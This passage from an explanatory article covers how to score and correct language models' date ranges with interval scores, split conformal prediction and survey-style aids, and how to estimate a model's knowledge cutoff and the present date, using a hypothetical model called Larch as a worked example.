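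Asking a model for a higher confidence level does little to make its ranges contain the answer more often. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63 percent of the time when Epstein and colleagues asked for 90 percent confidence, 59 percent when they asked for 95 and 64 percent when they asked for 99. They suggest that each attempt draws on only part of the possibilities. If that part held 65 percent of the probability, and each range covered the requested share of it, the three figures would be about 59, 62 and 64 percent, which is close to what they found. But a model that mostly ignored the requested level would produce much the same result.

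Specifying a confidence level is still better than leaving it open. When Qin and Andriushchenko specified 90 percent, coverage rose from 68 to 75 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 67 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In the same study, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65 to 73 percent but did not raise GPT-5.1's. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning.

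Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer in Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, so the figures may already be too low for the latest models. Dates could also give a different result, because models know many famous dates exactly and can capture them with even a narrow range. A test of date ranges should therefore report coverage separately for events that the model can't date exactly.

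Widening a model's date ranges would help most if they are already centered near the correct dates. *CausalDS* (2026), which asked twelve models to estimate cause and effect from data, classified 72 percent of the ranges that missed as centered but too narrow. But if a model tends to date events too recently, its ranges need to move earlier as well as widen.

### Scoring a range or a set of probabilities

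Coverage alone is a poor score, because a model could answer "between 1000 and 2026" every time and almost never miss. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, penalizes both width and misses:

interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the range misses
α = 1 − confidence level, so for an 80 percent range 2 ÷ α = 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10

Lower scores are better. For an event of 2016:

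| 80% range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 10 × 2 = 23 |
| 2008–2018 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2015–2017 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1900–2025 | 125 | 0 | 125 |

With a multiplier of 10, a model gets its best expected score by giving its honest 80 percent range. Moving the end of the range a year later always adds one point to the penalty. It removes ten points if the event happened after the original end, so the move improves the expected score only if the chance of that is more than one in ten. The same is true of moving the start a year earlier, so the best range leaves a 10 percent chance on each side. For a 99 percent range the multiplier is 200, so a single bad miss can outweigh many good answers.

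Qin and Andriushchenko scored the logarithms of their numbers so that questions about millions would not outweigh questions about percentages. That would be a mistake for calendar years, because 1996 and 2016 differ by only 1 percent, so a 20-year miss would hardly count.

For probabilities by year, Renda and colleagues' continuous ranked probability score is a good choice. In whole years, it takes the probability the model gave to that year or any earlier one, subtracts 1 if the event had happened by then, squares the result and adds up all the years. Take an event of 2016 again:

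2014: 20%, 2015: 50%, 2016: 30% → 0.2² + 0.7² + 0² = 0.53
1996: 70%, 2016: 30% → 20 × 0.7² = 9.8

Both answers give the right year a 30 percent probability, but the second scores far worse because the rest of its probability is 20 years away. If a model names a single year with certainty, its score is its error in years. Underwood and colleagues used a similar idea to train a program that dates passages of text. The program spreads its probability over 36 periods, and its training targets also gave some credit to periods next to the correct one.

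### Correcting ranges with known events

A user can correct a model's ranges without changing the model, by testing it on events with known dates. The method is called split conformal prediction. For a target of 90 percent:

1. Choose 99 events with known dates and ask the model for the year of each.
2. Calculate the absolute errors and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest error as the half-width of every new range.

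If Larch's 90th smallest error is 4 years and it dates a new event to 1987, the corrected range is 1983 to 1991.

The 90th smallest of the 99 known errors is the right one to use because the new event makes 100 events in all. If the new event is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than that one. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, though the ranges will be wider, and the errors don't have to follow a bell curve.

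For n test events and a 90 percent target, the half-width is the error at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The method needs at least nine events, and with exactly nine the half-width is the largest error. The 90 percent coverage is guaranteed only on average over possible sets of test events. With 99 events, the true coverage for a given set will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90.

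A fixed half-width treats every event alike, even though Larch may date the moon landing exactly and a local festival poorly. Two versions avoid this by starting from the model's own ranges. Epstein and colleagues widen each range by the same number of years at both ends. To find that number, they measure how far each true answer lies outside its range, counting distances inside the range as negative, and rank these distances instead of the errors. If true answers tend to lie well inside the ranges, the number is negative and the ranges shrink. Hobor and colleagues divide each error by the width of the model's range, so wider ranges grow more. This version fails if a model gives a single year, because the width is then zero.

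After correction, Epstein and colleagues' ranges reached almost exactly the requested coverage, and the interval score improved by 25 percent for 90 percent ranges and 59 percent for 99 percent ranges. Hobor and colleagues' corrected ranges came close to 95 percent coverage in most cases, but the researchers used at most 30 questions to calibrate each combination of model and subject. With 30 questions and a 95 percent target, the rule picks the largest error, so a single odd question can determine the width of every range.

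The signed dating error allows a further improvement when a model's errors lean one way. Instead of the 90th smallest absolute error, take the 5th and the 95th smallest of the 99 signed errors. Suppose they are −1 and +7 years, as they might be for a model with strong forward telescoping:

true date = date given − signed error
for an answer of 1987: from 1987 − 7 = 1980 to 1987 + 1 = 1988

This range also has a 90 percent chance of containing the true year. It is 8 years wide, while a symmetrical range that allowed for an error of 7 years in either direction would be 14 years wide.

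### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the new event could just as well have been one of the test events, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. Events near the cutoff often violate it. Suppose the test events all date from 2000 to 2020 and Larch's 90th smallest error is one year. A user then asks when a company last changed its chief executive. The last change was in May 2025, shortly before Larch's training text ended, but Larch gives the date of the previous change, in 2019. The corrected range runs from 2018 to 2020 and misses the correct date by five years.

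Adding recent test events to the old ones would help only a little, because the older events would still determine most of the ranks. Calibrating the last year or two separately is better, but it requires a set with many recent events. Qian and colleagues built such a set, drawing more than half of their financial facts from 2021 or later because current models' cutoffs fall in that period. No correction helps with events after a model's knowledge ends. For those, the model can justifiably answer at most "probably after my training data ends".

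Famous test events cause a similar problem. Lists of dated events mostly contain well-known ones, so the errors will be too small for the library in Wales. Even when the test set has the right mixture, the 90 percent is an average. If four-fifths of events are famous and their ranges contain the true date 98 percent of the time, the figure for obscure events could be as low as 58 percent:

0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%

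A user who cares about obscure events has to test the model on obscure events. The user also has to measure the model's errors again after changing the model version or the prompt, since Crane and colleagues reversed the direction of a model's mistakes about release dates by adding one instruction.

### Aids from survey research

Survey researchers use landmarks, fixed starting points and timelines to help people date events. Each technique has a counterpart for models, though researchers have only partly tested these counterparts.

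| Aid for people | Version for a model | Status for models |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark events | Ask whether the event came before or after one with a known date | Tested as an ordering task, proposed as a way to date events |
| Bounded recall | Rule out years that other evidence excludes | Only proposed |
| Recalling a date in parts | Ask for the year before the month and day | Accuracy tested separately for each, the sequence only proposed |
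| Calendar dates instead of "weeks ago" | Write "in 2012", not "14 years ago" | Tested on questions about past facts |
| Timelines that expose contradictions | Ask again in other words and compare the answers | Tested as a check on answers |

An obvious way to use landmarks is to narrow the date down step by step, asking first about a distant landmark and then about closer ones. The ordering tests by Wallat and colleagues suggest that this would work badly for a model that answers immediately. GPT-4 put events in the right order 79 percent of the time when they were 30 years apart, 70 percent at ten years, 64 percent at five and 57 percent at one. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting four such questions right in a row is:

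0.79 × 0.70 × 0.64 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

When asked directly, GPT-4 gave the right year for 77 percent of events, so asking whether an event came before or after a landmark is more useful for checking a direct answer than for replacing it. Suppose a model gives equal probability to 1957 and 1987, then answers that the event came after a landmark from 1972. If such answers are right 70 percent of the time, the probability of 1987 rises from 50 to 70 percent. In Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman's tests, models that reason before answering were far better at putting events in order, so narrowing the date step by step may work for them.

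The user should also give the landmark's date in the question. Otherwise the model may misdate the landmark, as people do.

A fixed bound could go in the question too, for example "The library opened between 1975 and 1990. In which year?" But people's answers tend to move toward the middle of such an interval, and a model's may as well. Applying the bound after the model has answered avoids this. Suppose Larch gives 2014 a probability of 20 percent, 2015 50 percent and 2016 30 percent, and a newspaper from December 2015 mentions that the event has already happened. The user can strike out 2016 and rescale the others:

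2014: 0.20 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 29%
2015: 0.50 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 71%

Anyone estimating the date of a past event can end the range at the present date without losing coverage.

Asking for the year first lets the model stop there if it can't give a more exact date. By Wallat and colleagues' scores, GPT-4 gave the exact day for roughly three-quarters of the events whose year it got right, and Llama 3.1 for only about a quarter. The comparison is rough, because the two prompts used different events, but it suggests that a user should usually accept a full date from GPT-4 and only the year from Llama. For some events it makes sense to ask for the month separately, because a model may correctly place an American election in November even when it can't give the year.

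Wallat and colleagues tested the effect of date wording with 1,000 questions about old *New York Times* articles. They removed the date from each question and then put it back in different forms. GPT-4 answered 28 percent correctly with no date, 32 percent with a phrase such as "5 years ago", 42 percent with a calendar year and 44 percent with the year at the start of the question. Across three models, putting the year at the start gave about 55 percent more right answers than leaving the date out. Much of that gain is unsurprising, because a question with no date may have several right answers. The more useful finding is that GPT-4 did better with a calendar year than with a relative phrase. The questions asked for facts, so the effect on questions that ask for a date is unknown, but stating landmarks and bounds as calendar years should also help.

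Rewording a question can also reveal that a model's answer is unreliable. In one example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answered that the footballer Bernardo Corradi played for Fiorentina in 2006. Asked when Corradi had played for Fiorentina, the model answered that he never had. The researchers reworded 3,000 questions in four ways and used the agreement between the answers to predict whether Llama 3.1's original answer was right. The predictions were 14.9 percent better than always guessing the same outcome, which helps but leaves many errors undetected.

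### Estimating a model's cutoff and today's date

The same steps can be used to estimate when a model's knowledge ends and, from that, the present date. Asking the model for the current year is a poor substitute. The fine-tuned OLMo 2 models in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* named the most common year in their post-training data, which does not indicate how long they have been in use. A model needs to estimate the present date only if the prompt does not state it.

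Larch gives April 2024 as its cutoff. The table lists what else the estimate needs. Each value in a row counts as equally likely.

| Quantity | Values in months | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| From the self-reported cutoff to the end of the model's knowledge | −7, −4, −1, 2, 6, 8, 10, 14, 20, 26 | Invented, to resemble the errors of real models |
| From the end of its knowledge to its release | 5, 7, 8, 23 | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B |
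| From its release to the user's question | 3, 9, 15 | Invented |

The first row follows the overall pattern of self-reports in Pęzik and colleagues' data. In the second row, the gap to release starts at the last drop in accuracy on news questions, except for Sonnet 4.5, where it starts at the reliable cutoff Anthropic publishes. The third row assumes that a question is equally likely to come in the first, second or third half-year after release.

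The estimate of Larch's own cutoff needs only the first row:

median: April 2024 + 7 months = November 2024
range: April 2024 − 7 months to April 2024 + 26 months = September 2023 to June 2026

With only ten values, a 90 percent range has to include all of them. For today's date, add one value from each row to April 2024. There are 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 combinations. Their median is 26 months, and 109 of them, or 91 percent, lie between 7 and 49 months:

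median: April 2024 + 26 months = June 2026
90 percent range: November 2024 to May 2028

The user is asking in December 2026, so the median is six months too early. It is still better than Larch's default of 2025, and it gives the right age, 36, for the woman born in March 1990.

A fixed bound improves both estimates. Larch can name the winner of the November 2024 US presidential election, so its knowledge cutoff is probably no earlier than that. That rules out the five lowest values in the first row and leaves 8, 10, 14, 20 and 26.

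| Estimate | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Own cutoff, before the bound | November 2024 | September 2023 to June 2026 |
| Own cutoff, after the bound | June 2025 | December 2024 to June 2026 |
| Today's date, before the bound | June 2026 | November 2024 to May 2028 |
| Today's date, after the bound | February 2027 | October 2025 to August 2028 |

One right answer about who won a race between two main candidates is weak evidence, because Larch could have guessed it. Right answers about several less predictable events from the same month would give a much firmer bound.

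The late end of the range for today's date depends heavily on GPT-OSS-120B, since every combination above 49 months includes its 23-month gap between cutoff and release. Paleka and colleagues report that this gap has been shrinking across models, so the late end is probably too late for a new model. But the calculation treats the rows as independent, and GPT-OSS-120B has both a long gap and one of the worst self-reports. If long gaps and bad self-reports tend to occur together, the true range is wider. The errors in the first row are also based on models from 2025 or earlier, so they may not suit newer ones. A developer could replace the invented values with measured ones, because it knows when it released each model and how many questions arrive each month.
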